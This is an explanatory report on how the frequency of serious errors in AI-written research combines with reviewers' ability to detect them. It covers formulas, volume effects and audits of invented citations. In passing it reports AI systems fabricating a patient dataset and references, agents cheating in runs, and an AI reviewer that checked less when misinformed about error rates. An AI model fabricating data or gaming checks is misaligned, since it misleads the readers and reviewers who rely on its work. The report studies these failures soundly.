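# Error frequency and error detectability in AI-generated research

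## What counts as an error, a reviewer and slop

Researchers increasingly use AI systems to write papers, and some systems now produce a whole paper, from idea to manuscript, with little or no human help. Error frequency is the share of such papers that contain a serious error before review. Error detectability is the probability that a given review process catches a serious error that is present. The number of errors that reach readers depends on both. If AI systems make fewer errors but reviewers miss a larger share of them, the number in published work can stay level or grow.

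Marit Moe-Pryce, a journal editor at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, told The Verge in May 2026 that blatant hallucinations (facts and references that a language model makes up) had disappeared from submissions. Yet one paper with invented but plausible citations had got past at least ten editors and two rounds of peer review. A month earlier, in *It's time for academics to take community action on AI* (2026), Moe-Pryce had predicted that invented references would soon disappear because both honest researchers and fraudsters would learn to remove them before submitting. Careless or fraudulent use of AI would then be harder for editors and reviewers to uncover.

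This is one editor's experience and provides no rates, but it illustrates the difference between how often the work is wrong and how likely someone is to notice, which people easily confuse. An editor who stops seeing absurd references may be receiving better papers, or papers that are just as careless but have cleaned-up bibliographies. The editor can't tell which until somebody looks up the references and follows the argument.

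### Who writes the research and who checks it

Usually a person does the research and uses a language model, a program that writes text on instruction, as an assistant. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the model as polishing sentences, formatting citations and writing first drafts, while the researcher stays responsible for the argument and for what the experiments mean. It cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers reported seeking AI help with their writing.

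Autonomous research agents carry out a whole research project. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called The AI Scientist. It proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing papers, writes and runs the code for the experiments, plots the results, and writes the paper section by section in a blank conference template. With the organisers' consent, the team sent three of the agent's papers to a 2025 machine-learning workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the team then withdrew it as planned. Kong and colleagues report that another agent, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

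The difference determines who reads the paper first. A researcher who ran the experiment can catch a model's mistake in describing it by reading the draft carefully. When an agent did everything, the first knowledgeable reader may be an editor or reviewer at a journal. Even for The AI Scientist's three papers, the developers picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and one of their criteria was that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Someone using a similar agent to pad out a list of publications has no reason to do this screening.

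In this report, a reviewer is any person or system that examines a paper and can report an error in it. This includes journal editors, to whom Moe-Pryce gives the largest share of the duty to weed out dubious papers, and peer reviewers, researchers in the same field whom the editor asks to assess the work. Publishers also used to employ copy editors who cross-checked citations, but Moe-Pryce says they have largely disappeared and editors now do their work, while several journals report submissions growing by close to 40% a year.

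AI reviewers are language models, or systems built on them, that read papers and report errors. People use the same name for tools with different jobs. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer imitates a conference by generating five reviews, combining them and deciding whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues judge it by how well its decisions match those of human reviewers. The checker that Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built for *To Err Is Human* has a narrower task. One model searches a paper for mistakes with a clear right or wrong answer, such as a faulty derivation or a miscalculated table, and a second model tries to remove the false alarms. Both models have instructions to ignore novelty and writing quality. If acceptance decisions depend mostly on whether a paper seems interesting, a system could predict them very well without finding a single error, so agreement with human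 decisions is weak evidence about how detectable errors are.

The last reviewers are the people who use a paper after publication. They may post their doubts on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, or find a fault when they try to build on a result. By then, other readers may have relied on the result.

A catch rate means little without a description of the review process, because there are many kinds of reviewer. Two peer reviewers with a manuscript and a few hours may miss errors that a programmer with the code would find in an afternoon.

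### Serious errors and surface cues

A serious error is a mistake that undermines a main claim of a piece of research. Typos, wrong cross-references and slips that an author could fix without changing the conclusions do not count. Researchers who study errors use somewhat different definitions. Bianchi and colleagues call a mistake "substantive" if it could change some of a paper's results or their interpretation, but also if it could confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious.

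One example shows how much the choice of definition matters. A 2018 paper on word embeddings (numerical representations of words) gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs, when it holds about 0.3 million. Both the AI checker and the human reader called this error substantive because it could mislead people. But if the experiments used the real dataset and only its reported size was wrong, the results still hold and the error is not serious in the strict sense.

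The other example is a 2021 paper on neural networks that process graphs. It contained a theorem that its method never gives two different graphs the same final representation if the functions the method uses have a similar property. The proof took two graphs with the same representation and concluded that their end nodes must be the same, with matching values node by node. But the last step of the method pools the values of the end nodes without recording which node each came from. Equal representations show only that the two pools held the same collection of values, which is less than the proof needed. If such a theorem is one of a paper's main claims, the error is serious even if someone later finds a valid proof, because the paper gave readers no good reason to believe the theorem.

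Careful judges will still disagree about borderline cases, so any figure for the frequency of serious errors depends on who classified them. In a sample of 60 papers, human readers confirmed 263 of the mistakes that the checker had flagged. The readers called 86 of these substantive, and the checker called 76 substantive. They agreed on 62 of the 100 that at least one of them called substantive.

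*FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find errors planted in scientific papers, uses a definition closer to the strict one. It first lists a paper's major falsifiable claims, then has a model insert a realistic conceptual mistake that "undermines or weakens" one of them. Each error therefore targets a major claim, though a mistake that only weakens the claim may not be serious.

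A surface cue is a sign of poor work, such as clumsy prose or an invented citation, that a reader can notice without checking the argument. Lu and colleagues list both surface cues and serious errors among the common failures of The AI Scientist. Its papers sometimes printed the same figure in the main text and the appendix, which is easy to see and does not affect the conclusions. The system also sometimes implemented a paper's main idea incorrectly. This error can invalidate the paper, and a reader who has only the manuscript may find no trace of it.

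Invented citations are harder to classify. They are serious errors when a main claim depends on them. Mostly, though, they suggest that an author who did not check the references may not have checked the statistics either. Cues also vary in how much effort they take to notice. Readers can spot a preposterous reference on the page, but they have to search the library catalogue to catch one with a believable title and a real scholar's name, which is presumably why the paper in Moe-Pryce's account got as far as it did.

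Reviewers have also long read good prose as a sign of care, but the evidence goes against this for papers written with AI help. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that among papers written without AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, while among papers written with AI help, they were less likely to. The data end in mid-2024, so they describe the effect of models that are now old.

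### Slop

Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its 2025 word of the year, defining it as low-quality digital content made with AI, usually in quantity (Fortune, *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says*, 2025). *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) proposes three typical features of slop, none of which requires the content to be false: it looks competent but has little substance, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and it is suited to mass production.

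In ordinary usage, factual errors are part of what makes a text slop. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. Nine answers mentioned a lack of relevance and seven mentioned factual problems. Other complaints included repetition, wordiness and incoherence. Three professional copy-editors then judged whether whole texts were slop. Their agreement was little better than chance, though they agreed somewhat more on which passages were bad.

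In research, slop is low-quality AI-generated work produced with little care for whether it is right or useful. A paper can be slop and contain no errors. Suppose an agent applies a well-known method to a hundred datasets that nobody was curious about and writes a paper on each. Every number may be correct, so a reviewer looking for errors would find none, but the papers would still waste their readers' time. Kommers and colleagues have something like this in mind when they mention scientists using slop to publish "a procession of incremental advances".

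Careful work can contain errors without being slop. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on papers from a leading AI conference held in 2018, years before chatbots could draft a manuscript. It flagged about four mistakes per paper, most of them minor.

Errors and slop also occur together. The blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, who worked through a published paper that an AI had contributed to and realised after a while that it was nonsense. He expects many more such papers to pass peer review "because they look technically correct".

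*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines slop in research papers as a recurring breakdown in the reasoning that connects a paper's parts, each of which looks plausible when read alone. It measures slop with six counts, including the share of citations that are never related to other work, the share of sentences that largely repeat earlier sections, and whether a paper with a table of results gives at least one concrete example. These are sensible signs of a badly argued paper, but none of them tests whether a claim is true, so a well-organised paper with a wrong central number would pass all six. The counts can also be gamed. When the researchers told a model to revise papers to reduce these patterns, the scores fell but the breakdowns in reasoning remained.

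### Finding an error and recognising an AI author

Much of the research with "AI" and "detection" in its title tests whether readers or software can tell that an AI wrote a text. Knowing whether an AI wrote a text is little help in judging whether its claims are true. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of social-media posts about disasters, gives the example of a person who posts a false rumour and an AI system that accurately restates an official warning. A perfect detector of AI authorship would flag only the warning.

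Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, tested whether urologists could tell AI-written abstracts from human ones. They took 15 published urology studies and paired each original abstract with three new ones, which three different models wrote from the text of the same study, so that only the writing and the choice of what to report would differ. Eight urologists read all 60 abstracts without knowing their origin. They recognised the AI-written ones 49.3% of the time and the human ones 62.4% of the time, and those who felt sure of their answers were right no more often. The study planted no errors and did not score the readers on finding any, so the 49.3% does not measure how often reviewers catch errors in AI-written work.

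Even the benchmark in *Science or Slop?* belongs partly in this category. Together, its six counts identify the AI-generated paper in a matched pair 85.9% of the time, far more often than software that looks only at word patterns. But the correct answer in each pair is the paper that an AI produced, whether or not that paper is wrong. Oh and colleagues have separate evidence that the counts track quality, since papers that a major conference rejected tend to score worse than those it accepted, although a rejection does not establish an error either.

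Authorship detection could serve as a crude screen for errors if AI-written papers were wrong much more often than others and few honest researchers used AI, but more than half of researchers now seek AI help. Even a flawless detector would flag many sound papers and miss every mistake that a person made unaided. Real detectors also wrongly flag formal or heavily edited prose and the work of non-native speakers, as Kong and colleagues note. Major venues have moved towards asking authors to declare their use of AI. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Yanan Sui, a workshop chair for the same conference in 2026, says that its main programme does not allow purely AI-written papers, but that journals and conferences usually lack the tools to recognise AI contributions reliably.

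*Artificial intelligence as author* (Öztürk et al., 2025) tested whether reviewers can recognise an article written entirely by ChatGPT. According to Sharma's (2025) summary for ear, nose and throat doctors, also titled *Artificial Intelligence as Author*, the model made up a dataset of nearly 1,000 cardiac-arrest patients, analysed it and wrote the manuscript. The researchers warned 14 experienced reviewers that an AI might be the author, but 11 did not recognise the article as AI-generated. The few who did pointed to surface cues such as template-like phrasing and repetitive language.

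For a doctor who might act on the paper, its worst fault was that the patients did not exist. The figure of 11 in 14 does not show how many reviewers suspected this, and neither do their recommendations. Six of the 14 advised rejection, but a reviewer can do that because a paper is dull or thinly argued, without noticing that its data are invented. The author can then send the same data to another journal.

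## How error frequency and detectability combine

Suppose a journal receives 100 AI-written papers and 40 of them contain a serious error. Its reviewers catch 32 of the 40 and miss 8. The error frequency e is then 40%, and the detectability d is 32 out of 40, or 80%. The undetected error rate u, the share of all reviewed papers that contain a serious error the review missed, is 8%. In general,

u = e(1 − d)

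where 1 − d is the miss rate, the chance that reviewers overlook an error that is there.

This formula is simplest under three assumptions, none of which holds in real review: no paper has more than one serious error, reviewers never raise a false alarm (a report of an error that is not there), and the journal rejects every paper that reviewers flag and accepts the rest.

Software engineers have long done the same calculation for bugs. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, reported that US software averaged about 5 defects per function point (a unit of program size) and that developers removed 85% of them before release. That left 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 defects per function point in the released software.

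Suppose a better AI model halves the error frequency to 20%. The table shows what happens to 100 papers if reviewers catch the same share of errors as before, and if they catch a smaller share.

| Error frequency (e) | Detectability (d) | Errors caught | Errors undetected | Papers accepted | Error share among accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 32 | 8 | 68 | 11.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 16 | 4 | 84 | 4.8% |
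| 20% | 60% | 12 | 8 | 88 | 9.1% |
| 20% | 50% | 10 | 10 | 90 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 40% | 8 | 12 | 92 | 13.0% |

Suppose a model starts making half as many errors, and reviewers had been catching 80% of them. If reviewers still catch 80%, the number they miss also halves. If they catch only 60%, they miss as many as before. At 50% or 40%, they miss more than before.

These percentages are made up. They show that undetected errors can increase while models improve, and how far detectability would have to fall for that to happen. Finding out whether it has happened would take measurements of both e and d for the same kind of paper and the same kind of review.

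### When undetected errors increase

The undetected error rate rises when the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error frequency shrinks. Write e₁ and d₁ for the values before a change and e₂ and d₂ for the values after it. The rate rises when e₂(1 − d₂) > e₁(1 − d₁), and dividing both sides by e₂(1 − d₁) gives

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁) > e₁ / e₂.

In the table, the error frequency halves, so the right-hand side is 2. The miss rate starts at 20%, so the break-even miss rate is 40%, reached in the row where d is 60%.

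Because the condition depends on the miss rate, a small drop in detection matters more when reviewers already catch most errors. Reviewers who go from catching 95% of errors to catching 90% double their miss rate, which is enough to cancel a halving of the error frequency. They miss 2 of 40 flawed papers when d is 95%, and still miss 2 when d is 90% and there are only 20 flawed papers. A drop from 50% to 45% is also five points, but it increases the misses by only a tenth.

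A planted-error test, in which researchers insert known errors and count how many of them reviewers find, can show how easily a miss rate multiplies. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the systems caught 93 errors, and the best one alone caught 71. At those rates, a journal that switched from using all of them to using only the best would miss 29 of every 100 errors instead of 7. Error frequency would have to fall to about a quarter of its previous level to keep the number of missed errors the same.

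Lower detectability can cancel only a limited reduction in error frequency, because u can never exceed e. Starting from the first row of the table, for example, a drop in error frequency to below 8% would lower the undetected error rate even if reviewers caught nothing. And where reviewers already miss at least half of all errors, the share they miss can at most double, so halving the error frequency can never leave u higher than it was.

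The same effect works in reverse, so catching more errors can greatly reduce the number that remain, even when the starting number changes little. Jones compares two imaginary software projects of equal size. One starts with 5,000 defects and relies on four rounds of testing. The other starts with 4,500 and adds formal inspections before the tests. Jones calculates that the first delivers 613 defects to customers and the second delivers 76. Nearly all of this difference comes from catching more defects, since the second project starts with only a tenth fewer. Both delivered figures are too low, because at several steps the calculation subtracts the new defects introduced by repairs instead of adding them. The corrected figures are about 835 and 91, so the comparison still holds.

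### Errors per accepted paper

Readers normally see only the papers a journal accepted, so they may care more about the error share among accepted papers than about u. Out of all reviewed papers, a fraction ed drops out because reviewers found the error. The accepted papers are the remaining 1 − ed, and the share of them that is wrong is

e(1 − d) / (1 − ed).

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the row where d is 50%, the undetected error rate rises from 8% to 10%, while the error share among accepted papers falls from 11.8% to 11.1%. The journal accepts two more flawed papers, but it accepts 22 more papers in total because the better model writes more sound ones. Someone who picks an accepted paper at random is therefore slightly less likely to get a flawed one, even though there are more flawed papers to clean up afterwards. Anyone who claims that AI-written research has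 become more or less reliable needs to say which denominator they are using.

Most selective venues also reject many papers in which nobody found an error, because space is limited. If this extra selection is unrelated to whether a paper is right, it removes the same proportion of sound and flawed papers, and the error share stays the same. But errors and fabrications often make results look better than they are. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) describes a simulated conference in which fabricated papers make up 3.3% of submissions, reviewers catch 75% of them, and the conference accepts 27% of all papers based on reviewers' scores. Its designers chose the 3.3% and the 75% to fit survey estimates and allowed a fabricated paper to look stronger than an honest one.

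With those values, u is about 0.8%, so reviewers miss fewer than one fabrication per 100 submissions. If the conference accepted every unflagged paper, fabrications would also make up about 0.8% of its programme. But it has only 27 places per 100 submissions. If the undetected fabrications look so good that all of them get a place, they make up 0.8 out of 27, or about 3% of the programme. This is the worst case, not a result of the simulation, but it shows that a venue can catch three-quarters of the fabrications it receives and still have nearly the same proportion of them in its programme as in its submissions.

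### When reviewers adjust to better models

The formula doesn't tie d to e. Medical statisticians usually treat the corresponding quantity, a test's sensitivity, as a fixed property of the test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends this for practical purposes but notes that sensitivity can vary with how common a disease is. A fixed value is a reasonable approximation for a blood test, since the chemistry doesn't depend on how many other patients are ill. But a reviewer may read less carefully when errors are rare.

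Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out what an office worker checking an AI's draft would do to keep the total time spent as low as possible. Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one important error. In the paper's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later.

After some minutes of checking, there is a probability u that the draft still contains an error the checker has not found. Another minute of checking has roughly a u/5 chance of finding it, which would save 600 − 10 = 590 minutes. The extra minute is worthwhile as long as u/5 × 590 is more than 1, so the checker should stop once u falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%.

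That threshold does not depend on the error frequency. If 40% of drafts contain an error, the checker reads for about 19 minutes, catches 97.9% of the errors and leaves 0.85% of drafts wrong. If the model improves and only 20% of drafts contain an error, the checker reads for about 16 minutes, catches 95.8% and still leaves 0.85% wrong. The better model saves checking time but does not make the finished work more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the error frequency falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile and u equals e.

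In a variant where the checker stops at the first error found, a better model slightly increases the share of drafts that go out with errors, from 0.60% when the model errs 30% of the time to 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time.

These results depend on the assumption that the chance of having found the error rises quickly at first and then levels off as the search continues. Lijo found that with other search patterns, u drifts as the model improves. The example also assumes that the checker cares about the full consequences of a missed error, but a peer reviewer who overlooks a bad proof in somebody else's paper seldom suffers them. A checker who counted a miss as a loss of 60 minutes instead of 600 would stop at 5/50 and leave 10% of drafts wrong, provided that at least that many were wrong to begin with.

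Misjudging the model's error rate has a larger effect. If checkers believe the model errs a tenth as often as it does, they stop too early, and ten times as many errors get through, provided they still check at all. Lijo tested a version of this on an AI reviewer that compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. This was one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it is only weak evidence about how people would behave.

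Factory inspection is an older example of better input leading to worse output, and it happens without inspectors changing their behaviour. Suppose inspectors take 20 items from each large batch. They pass the batch if all 20 are good. Otherwise, they check every item in the batch and replace the bad ones. When 20% of items are defective, about 99% of batches fail, and only 0.2% of the items that leave the factory are defective. When production improves and 5% of items are defective, more than a third of batches pass without a full check, and 1.8% of the items that leave the factory are defective. Minitab's *What is an average outgoing quality (AOQ) curve?* explains that the output is worst when the input is neither very good nor very bad.

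For large batches, the formula in O'Reilly's *Average Outgoing Quality* reduces to the proportion of defective items multiplied by the chance that a batch passes inspection, which has the same form as e(1 − d). Journals don't inspect papers in batches, but a reader who checks three papers by an AI system, finds nothing wrong and trusts the rest does something similar.

### The effect of volume

The undetected error rate, u = e(1 − d), is a share of the papers reviewed, so the total number of undetected errors in N papers is N × u. If a better model halves the error frequency while reviewers still catch 80% of errors, u falls from 8% to 4%. If the model also makes writing so easy that reviewers receive 300 papers instead of 100, the total rises from 8 to 12. The total grows whenever the number of papers increases by a larger factor than u shrinks.

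Growth of that size is already happening in machine learning. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). ICLR 2026, another of the largest, received 19,525 valid submissions (*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, 2026), and Arbuzov and colleagues report that the next ICLR is on course for more than 60,000. If the number of papers triples, u has to fall to a third of its old value to keep the total the same. These figures cover all submissions, and the number written by AI systems is unknown.

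Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone who reads a single paper cares about the chance that it is wrong. Someone who writes clinical guidelines has to take in all the research on a question, so the total number of errors matters too. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that the absolute number of failures is what counts where errors can do severe harm, so a lower error rate than people's is not reassuring if AI also produces far more research.

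A high volume of submissions can also make errors harder to detect. In Naito's model, reviewers have a total time C available, and proper review takes V × L, where V is the number of submissions and L is the time each one needs. Once V × L exceeds C, either some papers go without review or all of them get a more superficial one.

A model that makes fewer errors per paper can still leave more errors undetected if it increases the number of papers. Suppose a journal's reviewers have time to check 100 papers properly and catch 80% of the serious errors in them. If the journal receives 100 papers and 40% contain a serious error, the reviewers catch 32 errors and miss 8. Suppose a better model then halves the error rate to 20%, but submissions rise to 300. If the reviewers check 100 papers properly and accept the rest unread, they catch 16 errors and miss 44, so detectability across all submissions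 falls to about 27%. Few editors would knowingly accept 200 unread papers, but spreading the same reviewing hours over all 300 could have a similar effect.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. Reviewers' time is getting scarcer in some fields. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions to this shared reviewing service for computational linguistics rose from 10,518 in January to 17,087 in May. Over the same period, the number of reviewers rose from 8,633 to 10,636, and the number of qualified area chairs, who oversee the reviews, rose by nine.

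Poor review may in turn attract poor papers. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, points out that noisier review improves the odds for someone who submits a sloppy paper and hopes to get lucky. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) summarises a mathematical model of this "review death spiral" by Liu and Tan, in which extra submissions make reviewers less accurate, which attracts more weak submissions, until the system collapses. In such a spiral, N and e rise and d falls, and each change increases the total.

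*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) concludes from a related model that a conference can improve what it publishes by rejecting some papers at random before anyone reads them, provided that review quality is sensitive enough to workload. Both results are theoretical, and neither model counts serious errors directly.

Flawed papers that are rejected also add to the number published, because many authors resubmit them elsewhere. Suppose authors send a flawed paper to up to three journals without correcting it, and each journal independently has an 80% chance of catching the error. The chance that all three catch it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so almost half of such papers get published, even though each journal misses only a fifth of those it reviews. In practice, the journals' chances of catching an error aren't fully independent, because some errors are hard for any reviewer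 to find. Even so, u for a single journal understates the share of flawed papers that eventually get published.

### False alarms

Reviewers also object to things that are correct. Let f be the probability that the review flags a sound paper. The undetected error rate stays at e(1 − d), since a false alarm about one paper does nothing to the errors in others. But the journal now accepts fewer sound papers, and the error share among accepted papers becomes

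e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

In medicine, this quantity is one minus the negative predictive value, which is the probability that a patient with a negative test is healthy. *Testing as Prevention of Resistance in Bacteria Causing Sexually Transmitted Infections* gives the standard version of the formula. When f is 10%, the error share rises from 11.8% to 12.9% in the first row of the table, and from 11.1% to 12.2% in the row where d is 50%.

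In the formula, any flag on a flawed paper counts as a catch, just as any positive result for a sick patient counts in favour of a medical test. But a peer reviewer may reject a flawed paper over an imaginary fault and miss the real one. If false alarms are equally common for flawed and sound papers, they remove the same fraction of both, and the error share is again e(1 − d)/(1 − ed).

False alarms matter more for how far anyone can trust a flag. In the first row of the table, with f at 10%, reviewers flag 38 papers, 6 of them wrongly. In the row where e is 20% and d is 50%, they flag 18, 8 of them wrongly. f is still 10%, but there are more sound papers to flag by mistake and fewer real errors to find. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives a more extreme medical example. If a test detects 90% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people, about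 82% of its positives are correct when half the population is ill, but only about 19% are when one person in twenty is ill. An editor who learns that most flags are wrong may start to ignore them, which would lower d too.

The extended formula requires d and f for the same reviewers, and many experiments do not provide both. Litvak did not measure false alarms. *EduPanel* (2026) did, but for ratings of teaching videos rather than for research papers. Experts who checked an AI's ratings caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran twelve AI reviewers on clean papers and on papers with planted errors, and found false-positive rates below 10% for most of the reviewers. But those rates are shares of the objections raised, not of the papers reviewed, so they are not values of f. If a system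 raises ten objections to every sound paper and each has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 40% of sound papers receive at least one false alarm.

### Several errors in a paper, and worse ones

Bianchi and colleagues checked 2,500 machine-learning papers from 2018 to 2025 and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Most mistakes of this kind are minor, but with so many per paper, some papers probably contain more than one serious error.

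When a journal rejects papers for any serious error, a paper with several is more likely to be rejected than a paper with one. If reviewers have a 50% chance of catching each error independently, they have a 75% chance of catching at least one of two. So more flawed papers can pass review when models make fewer errors per paper. Suppose 40 papers in 100 have two serious errors each. Reviewers miss both errors in a quarter of them, so 10 flawed papers get through. A better model produces only 30 flawed papers in 100, with one error each. The number of errors has fallen from 80 to 30, but equally skilled reviewers now miss half of the flawed papers and let 15 through. If journals instead ask authors to correct the errors reviewers find and then publish the paper, a paper with several errors is more likely to be published with a flaw, because reviewers have to catch every error.

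Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A weighted total can account for this by sorting errors into grades of harm, multiplying the undetected error rate, e(1 − d), in each grade by a weight for that harm, and summing the results. If the undetected error rate falls in every grade, the total falls whatever the weights, and if it rises in every grade, the total rises. The weights can affect the direction only when the rate falls in some grades and rises in others.

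For example, suppose reviewers of 100 medical papers used to miss eight errors, one that could endanger patients and seven that only exaggerated a result. Now they miss six, three of each kind. The undetected error rate has fallen from 8% to 6%. But if we count a dangerous error as ten times as bad as an exaggeration, the weighted total of missed errors has nearly doubled, from 17 to 33.

Reviewers tend to catch blatant errors more often than subtle ones. The experts in the *EduPanel* experiment caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. Zubeldia and colleagues found the same tendency in almost all their AI reviewers. But subtle errors can also be harmful, so a high catch rate for blatant errors does not guarantee a low weighted total.

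High-severity defects make up about 18% of the defects delivered in each of Jones's two software projects (110 of 613 in one and 14 of 76 in the other), so the weights hardly change the comparison.

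## How often AI-written research is wrong

AI-written research has no single error rate. In the formula u = e(1 − d), e is the share of papers with a serious error, but most studies count something else, such as individual mistakes, invented references or runs in which an AI agent cheated. Converting one of these counts into another requires assumptions, as does applying a rate from easy tasks to hard ones.

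### Papers, claims and references

Suppose an AI system writes papers with 50 claims each, and each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that a paper contains at least one wrong claim is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the papers have 100 claims each, that chance rises to 63%, even though each claim is as reliable as before.

This calculation assumes that errors occur independently, but real errors tend to cluster. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references in 50 survey papers (articles that summarise a field) on language models and found 13 invented ones among 9,012, or 0.14%. If the 13 had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 11 of the papers. They affected only four, and two of those contained 11 of the 13. Because of this clustering, the per-paper error rate of 8% could not have been calculated from the per-reference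 rate alone.

The error rate also depends on how serious a mistake must be to count. Bianchi and colleagues give examples of both minor and serious mistakes. One robotics paper reported 500 optimisation steps in its text and 1,000 in a table. A paper on optimal control relied on an inequality that does not hold for the kind of policy it analysed, which invalidated three of its four main theoretical results.

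### A baseline from published papers

In their study, the share of papers counted as flawed depends heavily on the threshold. They used an AI checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine 1,600 papers from the ICLR conference (2018 to 2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and 400 from the journal TMLR (2022 to 2025). It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and a potentially substantive mistake in about 27% (23.8% for ICLR, 30.8% for NeurIPS and 36.0% for TMLR). Because "substantive" here includes mistakes that would merely confuse a reader, the checker would presumably have flagged fewer papers under the strict definition.

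The researchers tested the checker in two ways. To measure its precision, the share of flagged mistakes that are real, they manually reviewed all 316 flags in 60 papers that each had at least one potentially substantive flag. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Some of the false alarms came from the software that converted pages into text. In one paper, the software dropped a square root, and the checker then reported a correct formula as wrong.

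Recall, the share of real mistakes that the checker finds, is harder to measure because the researchers also need to know which mistakes the checker missed. They therefore planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers and ran the checker three times on each copy. On average, the checker found 60.0% of the planted errors. It did best on mathematical errors (66.7%) and worst on wrong cross-references (53.8%).

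These two figures allow a rough correction. The checker flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of those are real, it found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper, and if it finds 60% of all real mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5. This estimate depends on planted errors being as easy to find as natural ones. The 27% can't be corrected in the same way because the study does not report a separate recall for substantive mistakes.

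These figures don't measure the error rate of AI-written research, because people wrote most of the papers and about half date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The papers had also passed peer review, so the 27% corresponds to the error share among accepted papers, not to e. The study is still useful as a baseline. An AI-written machine-learning paper with five or six small mistakes would be no worse than what leading venues already publish.

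The average number of flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Papers have grown longer, but the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. AI assistance, haste, or more complicated methods may have contributed. The study did not record which authors used AI, so it can't separate these explanations.

### Invented references in AI-written papers

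Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI agent to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers checked the references in all 253 complete submissions, as they stood before review. A program searched the web for each reference and flagged those for which it found no match. It flagged at least one reference in 142 papers (56%) and none in the other 111.

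That figure is hard to interpret, because the organisers did not report how many of the flags were correct. A program that wrongly flags 1% of genuine references will flag about a quarter of papers with 30 references, even if every reference is real. Some of the flags were certainly correct, though. Several authors complained that their models had invented many references and that people had to correct them.

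The AI's share of the work also varied, and authors credited it with at least 95% of the work at every stage in only 23.3% of submissions. In the rest, a person contributed more and had a better chance of noticing a bad reference. The systems dated from 2025, so the 56% is weak evidence about current models.

An invented reference is often a visible flaw but not a serious error. Authors who disclosed problems with their models also mentioned faulty code and claims that went beyond the evidence. Either could invalidate a paper's main result, but the organisers had no automatic check for these problems and did not report how often they occurred.

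### Invented references in the published literature

Much larger audits cover published papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The best known is a letter to The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, excerpted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Their program checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the program looked up each reference's identifier, compared the record with what the paper had cited, and searched four databases for any reference that did not match. It was right about 91% of the references it labelled as invented.

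The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 900 over the whole period. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the widely reported result, a twelvefold increase in two years. HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that the number of invented references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025, which is the twelvefold increase, and then to 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose less, about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The number of invented references grew faster because the average affected paper came to contain more of them.

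Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for every cited title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. A search like this always misses some genuine references, because they are oddly formatted or because no database lists the source. The share of references not found was fairly stable until late 2022, so the team treated that share as the baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

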